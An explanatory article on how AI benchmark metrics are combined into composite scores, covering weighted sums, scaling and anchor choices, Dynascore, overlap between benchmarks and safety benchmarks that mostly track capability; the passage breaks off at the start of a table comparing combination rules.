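# Combining several AI benchmark metrics into one score: value functions, weights, disagreement and gaming

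## What a combined score is and what a value function does

People who evaluate an AI model usually measure several things, such as how many tasks it solves, how often it deals properly with a dangerous request, how often it states falsehoods, and how much each task costs to run. Each measured quantity is called a metric. A composite score is one number calculated from several metrics, and a value function is the rule for calculating it. A higher score means a better model for a stated purpose or person. Most public rankings of AI models use some kind of composite score.

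Value functions are older than AI. Decision analysts, who help organisations with choices such as where to put an airport, have worked with them for decades. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, sets out two modest requirements that a person's preferences must meet before a value function can represent them. The person must be able to compare any two options, and the comparisons must not run in a circle. Somebody who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate and hot chocolate to tea has no value function, because the drinks' scores would have to satisfy x > y, y > z and z > x, which is impossible.

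### Three models and no winner

Take three invented models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Unsafe requests handled properly | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | $2.00 |
| B | 62% | 62% | $1.00 |
| C | 40% | 90% | $0.50 |

Sometimes choosing between models in a table like this requires no judgement about which metrics matter more. One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. A fourth model with 65%, 62% and $1.00 would dominate B, because it beats B's 62% on the first metric and ties on the other two.

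This happens with real models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort had the highest score, 58, at $10.04 per task. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower and cost $13.04 per task, so nobody has a reason to pick it if score and cost are all that count. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. Whether Opus 5.5's three extra points are worth another $8.77 per task depends on the buyer and the intended use.

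A solves the most tasks but is worst on the other two metrics, C solves the fewest but is best on the other two, and B is in the middle on all three. None of them dominates another, so ranking them requires someone to judge how much of one quality is worth how much of another, however precisely the metrics are measured.

### The additive form

The most common value function is a weighted sum:

V = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wn·vn

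Here v1 is the value of the model's result on the first metric, and the weight w1 is the multiplier on that value. Each v comes from a single-metric value function, a curve that turns a raw result into a value, usually from 0 to 1. The evaluators decide in advance which raw results get the values 0 and 1, and these results are called anchors.

For the three models, let the anchors be 0% and 100% on tasks and on safety, so that 90% becomes 0.90. For cost, let $2.50 be value 0 and $0 be value 1, with a straight line between. Then $2.00 becomes (2.50 − 2.00) / 2.50 = 0.20, $1.00 becomes 0.60 and $0.50 becomes 0.80. With weights of 0.6 on tasks, 0.3 on safety and 0.1 on cost, the sum for A is

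V(A) = 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.680.

Other weights give other results:

| Weights (tasks, safety, cost) | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.680 | 0.618 | 0.590 | A, B, C |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.530 | 0.618 | 0.740 | C, B, A |
| 0.55, 0.10, 0.35 | 0.605 | 0.613 | 0.590 | B, A, C |

Each model comes first under one of the three sets of weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) states more generally that every set of weights produces its own ranking of the models.

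To rank results, the v's only need to give better results higher numbers, but once those numbers are added together, the distances between them matter too. On the cost scale above, going from $2.00 to $1.00 adds 0.40 and going from $1.00 to $0.50 adds 0.20, which implies that the first saving is worth exactly twice the second. Morton calls this strength of preference and illustrates it with drinks on a hot day. A thirsty person may slightly prefer iced tea to iced coffee and strongly prefer either to nothing, so the two drinks should get scores close together, far above the score for no drink. An observer can see which drink the person takes but not how strong the preference was, so evaluators have to ask, and the answers can be wrong.

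### Exchange rates, compensation and floors

Weights set the exchange rates between metrics, even when they are presented as statements of importance ("safety counts for 30%"). An exchange rate is how much of one metric can be given up for one more unit of another without changing the combined score, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains it with indifference curves. An indifference curve joins all the combinations of two metrics that somebody finds equally good, and its steepness at any point is the exchange rate there.

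With straight-line values the rate follows from a little algebra. Write R1 for the distance between the two anchors on metric 1. An improvement of one raw unit on that metric raises v1 by 1/R1, and so raises V by w1/R1. The same holds for metric 2. A gain on one metric cancels a loss on the other when the two changes in V are equal, so

one unit of metric 1 is worth (w1/R1) / (w2/R2) units of metric 2.

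Under the first set of weights, one percentage point of tasks solved adds 0.6/100 = 0.006 to V, one point of safety adds 0.003, and a $1 reduction in cost per task adds 0.1/2.50 = 0.04. One point of tasks solved therefore adds as much to V as two points of safety or a $0.15 reduction in cost per task (0.006/0.04). A buyer can check trade-offs like these against common sense, which isn't possible with the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 alone.

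The anchors matter as much as the weights. If the zero point for cost moves from $2.50 to $5.00 and the weights stay the same, each dollar saved adds only 0.02 to the score, and the same percentage point of tasks is now worth $0.30. A reader who knows only that cost has a weight of 10% therefore knows almost nothing about how much cost counts.

Changing a weight also changes how much of one metric a user would give up for another, whether or not the user thinks of it that way. Ma and colleagues give the case of a user who would give up half a gibibyte of saved memory for one more point of accuracy, which makes each gibibyte worth two points. If that user doubles the weight on memory and changes nothing else, they would give up only a quarter of a gibibyte for the same point.

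Compensation means letting a strong result on one metric make up for a weak result on another. Under the first set of weights, gaining ten points on tasks exactly offsets losing twenty points on safety, because 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06. A weighted sum sets no limit on this. A free model that solved every task but handled no unsafe requests properly would score 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.70, ahead of all three models in the table.

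Evaluators who find that unacceptable can add a floor, a minimum result required on one metric regardless of the results on the others. A floor of 50% on safety excludes A, which scored 40%, despite its combined score of 0.680.

### Three uses of a composite score

People use composite scores to measure the field's progress over time, to choose a model, and to steer what developers work on. These uses make conflicting demands, so people need to know which of them a score is meant for. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for a good benchmark (a standard test for AI models), and one is that its makers describe how people should and should not use the score.

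Measuring progress requires a scale that stays the same as models change. This conflicts with steering development, which requires tests that developers cannot study in advance and new tests once the old ones are too easy. Artificial Analysis (2026) faced this conflict with its Intelligence Index. When it announced version 4.2 in September, the company explained that it had deliberately held back updates to keep the index stable through several large model launches, but it updated the index because models were advancing so fast. It dropped a science test that the best models had largely mastered and, to prevent gaming, put more weight on tests with hidden answers.

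Version 5 followed in late October, with five of its nine tests new or upgraded. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, or soon will be able to) was 12 points behind the leader. The gap had been 3 points in version 4.3, seven weeks earlier. New models had come out in between, but the tests had also changed, so the two figures can't be read as a trend.

Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. The company describes it as a single, consistent scale estimated with item response theory, a statistical method that infers the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the index for that consistency. On that index, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best proprietary models when its weights came out in November.

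A combined score designed to track AI progress can be a poor guide to choosing a model to buy. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges many benchmarks into one measure of general capability, so that people can compare models released years apart. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain. That score would mislead a buyer who needs a model only for that domain.

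The same goes for the Intelligence Index, where no model led all nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind overall, came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%. In its methodology, Artificial Analysis says the index may not apply directly to every use case. The company's home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, also has a tool that recommends models based on the user's priorities across intelligence, speed and cost.

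A score can also fail in the opposite way, ranking models well but measuring change badly, and this is harder to spot. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents a price index for AI services that adjusts for model quality, estimated from benchmark results. Some of the benchmarks were flagged for contamination, meaning that test questions may have leaked into the training data. Leaving them out barely changed the ranking of the models, with an agreement of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. But it changed the price index by 0.49 log points a year, when the total measured fall in prices was 0.73, because the distances between the models shifted even though their order held. This shift matters to an economist measuring the rate of change, even if a buyer looking for the best model can ignore it. A stable ranking, which is often cited to defend a leaderboard, therefore doesn't establish that the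 score can measure progress.

Using a combined score to steer development is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it. Developers also have little reason to improve a quality that the score leaves out, even if nobody cheats.

### From averages to utility functions

When leaderboards became common in language research, they normally left out cost, speed, size and fairness. GLUE, a 2018 collection of language-understanding tests, and the benchmarks that followed it ranked models by an average of accuracy or similar measures. This gives every test equal weight and the omitted properties zero weight.

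Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, used basic microeconomics to argue against this. People who read a leaderboard are consumers of models, they argued, and each has a utility function, the economist's name for a personal value function. One reader gets more out of a large model with 95% accuracy, another gets more out of a smaller one with 90%, and neither is mistaken. They also treat the leaderboard as a consumer, which they admit is unorthodox for an inanimate thing, so that they can compare its implied utility function with a practitioner's.

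A leaderboard's value function differs from a practitioner's in three ways. A gain in accuracy counts on the leaderboard only if it lifts the model past a rival, whereas a practitioner benefits from any gain. The leaderboard's function sets the cost of running a model to zero. A model also gets no credit on a typical leaderboard for coping with unfamiliar data or for treating demographic groups equally.

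They give a small example of how a leaderboard steers what developers build. Suppose a very simple model gets 78% on some task, a somewhat better one 81%, and the large state-of-the-art model 92%. A lightweight model with 85% might be what many people need, but its developer gains nothing on the leaderboard by building it. They therefore predict that few such models will appear, and they point to one leaderboard where most entries were large models above 85%.

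That is weak evidence for a causal claim, and they concede that people built small, fast models anyway. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it was derived from, and kept 97% of that model's language understanding. Their more careful claim, that the incentive to build it came from outside the leaderboard, seems right.

Since no single ranking can satisfy every reader, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed that leaderboards require developers to report size, speed and energy use. Readers could then set their own weights, re-rank the models, and filter out any that miss a requirement, which acts as a floor. Ma and colleagues built such an interface a year later, with a default composite score, the Dynascore, that users can re-weight. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) continues this approach, defining a benchmark score as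 metric results multiplied by weights derived from human preferences.

So far, published indices do only part of what a value function does. Artificial Analysis reports the cost per task next to its Intelligence Index, but the index weights only test results, so readers have to decide how to trade results against cost.

### For and against one number

The best argument for a composite score is that choosing between models requires ranking them. A hospital that can install only one model, for example, has to decide which is best overall. People also do this badly when they try to weigh several metrics in their heads. *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (Morton and Fasolo, 2009) reviews the psychology and describes how people often use shortcuts that avoid trade-offs, such as picking the option that is best on the most important criterion and looking at the rest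 only to break ties. Someone who applied this shortcut to the three models, with task success as the most important criterion, would choose A without considering its 40% on safety.

People are also inconsistent when they do make trade-offs. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman that Morton and Fasolo describe, people chose between two jobs, one with a shorter commute and the other with more company at work. Some were told to imagine that their current job had a very short commute and little company, and 70% of them chose the job with the shorter commute. Among those told to imagine the reverse, only 33% did. Both groups were offered the same two jobs, but the imagined current job changed which difference felt like a loss.

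A written value function gives the same order whatever the starting point. But the weights still have to come from people with the same biases, and Morton and Fasolo note that answers to the same underlying question can vary dramatically with its context. Writing the function down lets people notice and argue about this inconsistency, but doesn't remove it.

The best argument against a combined score is that it discards what a user most needs to know and replaces it with the publisher's values. If the three models are scored only on tasks and safety, with equal weights, A and C tie at 0.65, although hardly anybody would be indifferent between them.

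*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a study of how AI models affect the people who use them, found in real data that a model's rank can depend on which metrics are combined. GLM-5.2 ranked near the bottom when the researchers pooled all the positive metrics, yet it had the best positive results of any model on support for creativity. Another model, Terra, ranked slightly above Luna on the positive metrics, but removing either of two component benchmarks reversed their order. The researchers conclude that judgements of capability will almost always depend on which capabilities someone has chosen to value most.

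This objection is strong against a single published ranking that readers take as plain fact about the models. It is much weaker against a score made by a buyer who picks the weights, knows the exchange rates they imply and keeps the full table at hand, because that score reflects the buyer's own values. Many decisions fall between these two cases, as when a company, regulator or public body needs one ranking for people who want different things. Arrow's theorem, a result about merging several people's rankings into one, limits how well any method can do that.

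## Choosing the metrics and putting them on one scale

The choice of metrics for a composite score affects how much each quality counts, even before anyone sets weights. Leaving a metric out gives it a weight of zero, and including two metrics that measure the same thing counts it twice. With equal weights on tasks and safety, models A and C tied at 0.65. Suppose the evaluators add a second test of task success, on which every model gets the same result as on the first, and again weight everything equally. A now gets (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.73 and C gets (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.57, so A is well ahead even though the second test added no information about either model.

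### How much benchmarks overlap

Many benchmarks rank models in much the same order. The usual measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 for pairs drawn from 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as a maths test and a coding test, so benchmarks from different categories overlap nearly as much as those from the same one.

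These figures are probably somewhat high. Epoch AI warns that results spanning many years raise correlations, since a 2019 model will score below a 2025 one on almost any benchmark. It also required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks.

Other researchers have asked how few dimensions are needed to reproduce a table of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks, and estimated that the six provide about 1.7 independent signals. Dropping one of them, MMLU-Pro, changed the estimate by less than 0.02. In cybersecurity, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) found that one component accounted for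 95% of the variation across 23 tasks, though with only ten models.

The share was lower, about half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a broader set of benchmarks. A weaker second component separated models good at agent tasks (multi-step jobs done with software tools) from models good at vision and hard maths. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title.

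The same essay offers two explanations for the dominant first component. One ability may underlie most tasks, or developers may be working on everything at once because customers want it. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, but the difference matters when deciding whether to drop a benchmark as redundant. If the correlation comes from what developers choose to work on, the benchmark could stop being redundant as soon as one developer changes its priorities.

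A score counts something twice when two of its metrics measure the same thing the buyer cares about. The remedy is to decide how much that thing should count in total and split that weight between the two metrics. A high correlation between two metrics doesn't by itself show double counting. A buyer who needs both coding and maths has good reason to include both, even if models that are good at one are nearly always good at the other.

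Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, automate this division of weight. They compare the benchmarks' written descriptions, add up each benchmark's similarity to every benchmark on the list, including itself, and give it a weight proportional to one divided by that sum. If two benchmarks have identical descriptions and nothing else on the list resembles them, each has a sum of 2 and gets half the weight of a benchmark unlike any other. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks to a collection of 148, models moved by an average of 1.95 ranks under equal weights and 0.63 under the similarity-based weights.

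The new weights hardly changed how well the scores predicted results on benchmarks left out of the calculation, but using the whole collection instead of a curated list of ten improved those predictions by about 0.035 in rank correlation. So it seems better to keep overlapping benchmarks at a reduced weight than to delete them, at least when the results already exist. When money is short, one benchmark may be enough to represent a group of overlapping ones. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) compared 12 benchmarks and found that MindCube was among the best predictors of seven of the other 11.

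### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Overlap is harder to notice when two metrics have different names. A buyer might put half the weight on capability and half on safety, but if the safety benchmark mostly measures capability, capability has nearly all the weight.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happens. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread. They used the first principal component, the weighted sum on which the models differed most, as each model's capability score. It captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark oriented so that higher means safer.

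| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
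| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so the benchmarks in the first three rows are about as closely correlated with capability as capability benchmarks are with each other. Around half of the safety benchmarks were this closely correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Such benchmarks make this easy because a developer can raise the score by training a bigger model.

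The formula for a metric can decide which group it falls into. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Two common measures of this are the Brier score and the root-mean-square calibration error. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score tracks accuracy so closely because it adds the calibration error to another term, which shrinks as accuracy rises. An evaluator who uses the Brier score to represent honesty about uncertainty is therefore mostly counting accuracy a second time.

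A metric that correlates this closely with capability adds little information to a composite score that already includes capability. Truthfulness and moral knowledge are still important, and a user benefits from a truthful model regardless of what made it truthful.

Later studies support the warning about individual benchmarks but make it harder to generalize about safety as a whole. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Capability labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" barely separated one group of benchmarks from another. Safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often correlated weakly and sometimes negatively.

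They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias test, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so the bias component of a composite score built from company reports may well measure reasoning.

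In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across up to 192 models and found that a single safety factor could not adequately summarize the results. One factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful.

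Averaging those three benchmarks and labelling the result "safety" therefore counts strict refusal twice and willingness to answer once. The average favours models that refuse a lot, although no one decided that it should. Giving the two kinds of error separate weights would be better, because how much harm each does depends on the use.

Tests of AI agents disagree too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B had the safest score on AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent gets with a harmful task, but it was the worst at correctly labeling harmless activity logs as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a model can score well because it is too weak to complete the task.

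Wang and colleagues also show that such correlations are unreliable when they come from only a few models. The correlation between these two measures was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found safety less fragmented. It tested 37 alignment behaviours, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, within one framework and concluded that they form a general factor. The shared framework may be part of the reason. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks' both using an AI model to judge answers predicted similar rankings better than their covering the same subject. On present evidence, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a safety benchmark adds information, or that one can replace another. Ren and colleagues recommend publishing each safety benchmark's correlation with capability, which is easy to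 do, but the figure has to be recalculated as models change.

### Formulas for a common scale

Evaluators have to convert the metrics they choose to a common scale, because they can't add percentages, dollars and seconds. They also have to make sure that every metric runs in the same direction and uses the same denominator. Berriche and colleagues found two cybersecurity benchmarks that score the same kind of task, but lower numbers are better on one and higher numbers are better on the other. On another task, the model Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. The benchmark ignored unreadable answers and reported 100%, but counting them as wrong gives 0.2%.

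The common scaling methods are these, where x is a model's raw result:

| Method | Value of x | Changes when other models join the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − worst) / (best − worst), over the listed models | yes |
| z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation, over the listed models | yes |
| Fixed anchors | (x − x0) / (x1 − x0), with x0 and x1 chosen in advance | no |
| Correction for guessing | (x − g) / (1 − g), where g is the score that guessing earns | no |
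| Curved value function | any curve from 0 at x0 to 1 at x1 | no |

For a metric such as cost, where lower is better, the z-score needs its sign reversed. The formulas with two end points work unchanged, because "worst" and x0 are then the high values.

Min-max scaling is popular because it needs no judgement. On each metric, the best listed model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. But the worst model's score then affects how much a gain in the raw score on that metric counts relative to gains on other metrics, for every model on the list.

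### How a bad model can reverse the ranking

We can score A, B and C again with weights of 0.5 on task success, 0.25 on safety and 0.25 on cost. Success and safety keep their anchors of 0% and 100%, and cost gets min-max scaling. A costs $2.00, B costs $1.00 and C costs $0.50, so the cost values are 0 for A, (2.00 − 1.00) / 1.50 = 0.67 for B and 1 for C, and C has the highest combined score.

Suppose someone adds model D, which solves 50% of tasks, handles 50% of unsafe requests properly and costs $10.00 per task. B is better than D on all three metrics. But the cost range now runs from $0.50 to $10.00, so A's cost value rises from 0 to (10.00 − 2.00) / 9.50 = 0.84.

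| Model | Score before D | Score with D | Score with fixed anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.653 |
| C | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.644 |
| D | – | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The order of the first three models reverses, from C, B, A to A, B, C, although their results and the weights are the same as before. D's much higher price reduces how much a dollar counts relative to task success. Before D was added, saving a dollar raised the score by 0.25 / 1.50 = 0.167, the same as gaining 33 percentage points of task success. With D included, it raises the score by 0.25 / 9.50 = 0.026, the same as gaining five percentage points, so A's high price now hardly matters.

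This breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the order of two models shouldn't depend on which other models are listed. A developer could exploit this to improve a model's position by submitting a second, terrible one. Methods that combine rankings instead of scores can break this condition too.

z-scores have the same weakness in a milder-looking form. They measure each result in standard deviations from the average of the listed models. Among A, B and C the standard deviation of cost is $0.62, so a dollar saved is worth 1.6 standard deviations. With D it is $3.86, and the same dollar is worth 0.26.

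Fixed anchors prevent the reversal. Suppose the value of cost is 1 − cost/$4, or 0 if the cost is above $4. Then A gets 0.50, B 0.75, C 0.875 and D 0. The last column shows the resulting scores. Removing D would not change the scores of A, B or C.

Evaluators still have to choose the anchors, and their choice can determine the winner. If they had set the zero point at $2.50, as in the first worked example, A would score 0.600, B 0.615 and C 0.625, which reverses the order. A and C switch places when the zero point is $3. Fixed anchors stop the ranking from changing by accident, but they don't make the ranking right. A defensible zero point comes from the intended use, for example the price at which a buyer would rather have a person do the task.

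Anchors also need maintenance. Every model that costs more than the zero point scores 0, so cutting a price from $10 to $5 doesn't raise the score if $5 is still above the zero point. If most models end up beyond an anchor, the evaluators have to move it and recalculate the old scores.

### Guessing and diminishing returns

On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns about 25%, so 0% is a poor zero point. Correcting for guessing turns 40% into (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20 and 90% into 0.87. The correction doesn't change how models rank on that test, but it makes each raw point count a third more in a composite score, because the range from guessing to a perfect score is only 75 points wide.

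The correction works only if the metric gives every uninformative strategy the same score, and some metrics don't. R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model labels logs of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe logs that the model labels "unsafe" with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction p of the logs are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 2p / (1 + p). In R-Judge p is 0.527, so this strategy scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that it scored higher than five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe logs to some extent.

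Using balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and on unsafe logs, is better than setting the zero point at 0.690. That zero point would give those five models negative values even though they do something useful. Always giving the same answer scores exactly 0.5 on balanced accuracy, so the usual correction works. It changes DeepSeek-V3's 0.85 to 0.70 and Claude 3 Haiku's 0.51 to 0.02.

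All the calculations so far use straight lines, which treat each extra point or dollar as worth as much as the last, and often it isn't. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small gain in benchmark score can be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The value of an extra point to a user can also vary. For someone who checks every answer by hand, going from 40% to 60% of tasks solved may matter more than going from 75% to 95%. For someone who wants to leave a system unattended, going from 98% to 99% may matter more than either, because it halves the number of failures.

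Cost usually needs a curved value function, because prices differ by large factors. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2022) estimated that running a million searches costs between $0.04 and $183.60, depending on the search system. If value falls in a straight line from $0 to $183.60, systems that cost $0.07 and $4.03 get almost the same value, though the second is more than 50 times as expensive.

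A logarithmic curve gives equal value to equal percentage savings. For the invented models, with anchors at $4 and $0.25, it is

v = ln(4 / cost) / ln(16).

Each halving of the price now adds 0.25, so A gets 0.25, B 0.50 and C 0.75. With the same weights, A and C tie at 0.6125 and B scores 0.59. The straight line from $4 put A first, so the shape of the curve matters here as much as the anchors did. Valuing every halving equally suits a company that spends a fixed budget on as many tasks as possible. Someone with ten tasks a month should probably use the straight line, because each dollar saved is worth the same to them.

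Some published scores instead use curves to estimate a model's ability. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each benchmark, which gives the expected score for a model of a given general capability. Lin and Lin do much the same with two numbers per benchmark, one for its difficulty and one for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Easy tests can then distinguish among weak models, and hard tests among strong ones, on a single scale. (Head-to-head tests produce Elo ratings, as in chess, which Artificial Analysis rescales in its own way.) These curves estimate how able a model is, but a buyer still has to judge what more ability is worth.

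### Dynascore

The Dynascore of Ma and colleagues estimates exchange rates from the models themselves rather than from anchors that people supply. Dynaboard, the platform that calculates it, ran every submitted model on the same hardware and measured its performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. The platform tested fairness by swapping names and gendered words in the input and counting how often the model's answer stayed the same. It tested robustness the same way, using typing errors and paraphrases.

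The first step is to turn each metric into what economists call a good, something people always want more of. Memory used is not a good, so the platform subtracts it from 16 GB and calls the result memory saved.

Next it sorts the models by performance and takes each neighbouring pair. For a metric M it divides the difference in M by the difference in performance, ignores the sign, and averages over all pairs:

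AMRS(M) = average of |M(i) − M(i+1)| / |perf(i) − perf(i+1)|.

AMRS stands for average marginal rate of substitution, the average exchange rate between M and performance across the list.

Dividing each metric by its AMRS converts it into points of performance. The Dynascore is the weighted sum of the converted metrics:

Dynascore = sum of w(M) × M / AMRS(M).

By default, performance has a weight of 0.5 and the other metrics share the rest equally, so four other metrics would each have a weight of 0.125. Ma and colleagues explain that weighting all five equally would favour useless models that are fast and small.

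They chose this method over z-scores because of results like those for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One entry was a majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common answer. It scored 32.41 on performance, while the language model T5 scored 67.16. But T5 used far more memory than the other entries, so its average z-score was −0.07, below the baseline's 0.10. The Dynascore sensibly ranks T5 above the baseline, 37.53 to 22.78.

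This is good evidence against z-scores when a metric has an extreme value, but the choice of metrics is also part of the problem. A program that always gives the same answer gets a perfect 100 for both fairness and robustness, because changing the input never changes its output. On sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), Dynascore still ranks the baseline above FastText, a small and fast model, although FastText scored 53.32 on performance and the baseline scored 35.93. Requiring a minimum performance score would have excluded the baseline under either method.

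When Ma and colleagues split the weight on sentiment analysis between accuracy, speed and memory, FastText rose from last place to third and passed T5. Santhanam and colleagues applied Dynascore to search systems with weights of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.25 each on cost and delay, and versions of ColBERTv2 came first on both datasets. On one dataset, a cheaper system, BT-SPLADE-L, generally came first when cost and delay had much more weight than accuracy. Running ColBERTv2 on a graphics processor was worthwhile when cost had very little weight, but not under most other weightings.

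### What the observed trade-offs measure

Dynascore's default exchange rates are based on the assumption that differences between submitted models reveal how much of one quality people would give up for another. In the published results for natural language inference, seven models make six neighbouring pairs, and the differences in memory per point of performance are roughly 1.9, 1.5, 64.9, 2.8, 0.1 and 0.9 GB. The average is about 12 GB per point, and 90% of that comes from one pair, ALBERT and T5.

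ALBERT and T5 are only 0.13 points apart in performance, so dividing by that difference gives a very large number. There is also no trade-off between them, because ALBERT performs slightly better and uses less memory (2.18 GB to T5's 10.62). Ma and colleagues know that such pairs occur, and assume that the gain in performance would have required that much extra memory if the two models had been equally good overall. Here, the assumption treats a clear win for ALBERT as evidence that people would accept 12 GB of extra memory use for a single point.

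Memory therefore hardly affects the score, whatever its weight. T5 needs 8.44 GB more than ALBERT, but with a weight of 0.125 this lowers its score by only about 0.09 points, when both models score between 37 and 38. Removing T5 from the list would lower the exchange rate to about 1 GB per point, and memory would then count more than 11 times as much for every remaining model. The same problem arose with model D, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores will change as developers add models.

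A larger collection of models would make the average steadier, but it would still describe what developers built. Ma and colleagues describe the AMRS as the rate at which model creators, as a group, make the trade. Market prices can reflect buyers' preferences because buyers who find a price too high don't pay it, but nobody buys anything on a leaderboard. A year earlier, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had argued that leaderboards gave developers no reason to save memory or time. If they were right, the submitted models show what people build without an incentive to save either, and rates taken from those models carry the old leaderboards' bias into the new score.

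Ma and colleagues present their rates as a starting point for users to adjust, and they suggest studying practitioners' actual preferences in future work. This is a fair defence for users who do adjust the rates, but everyone else sees the ranking that the default rates produce. The defaults would more plausibly reflect these users' preferences if they were based on a few direct questions to users, such as how much memory they would give up for one more point of accuracy.

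## Choosing the formula: sums, products, minimums and floors

Once the metrics are on a common scale, evaluators have to choose a formula for combining them. Most choose a weighted sum, but then there may be no weights that rank a balanced model first.

### Why B never wins a weighted sum

Consider the three invented models on task success and safety alone. A has 90 and 40, B has 62 and 62, and C has 40 and 90. If success has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, then

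V(A) = 90w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 50w

V(B) = 62w + 62(1 − w) = 62

V(C) = 40w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 50w.

The scores of A and C always add up to 130, so at least one of them is 65 or higher. B therefore never comes first, even though neither A nor C dominates it. B did win under one set of weights in the first worked example, but only because cost counted too. On a graph of success against safety, B lies below the straight line between A and C, and no weighted sum can put such a model first. A model with equal results on both metrics would need more than 65 on each to come first.

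This isn't always a fault. If one point of success is worth the same as one point of safety at every level, A and C are better than B. But a buyer who finds A and C too one-sided can't express that by adjusting the weights.

### Means that favour balance

The table shows six rules applied to the same results, with equal weights where the rule has weights.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
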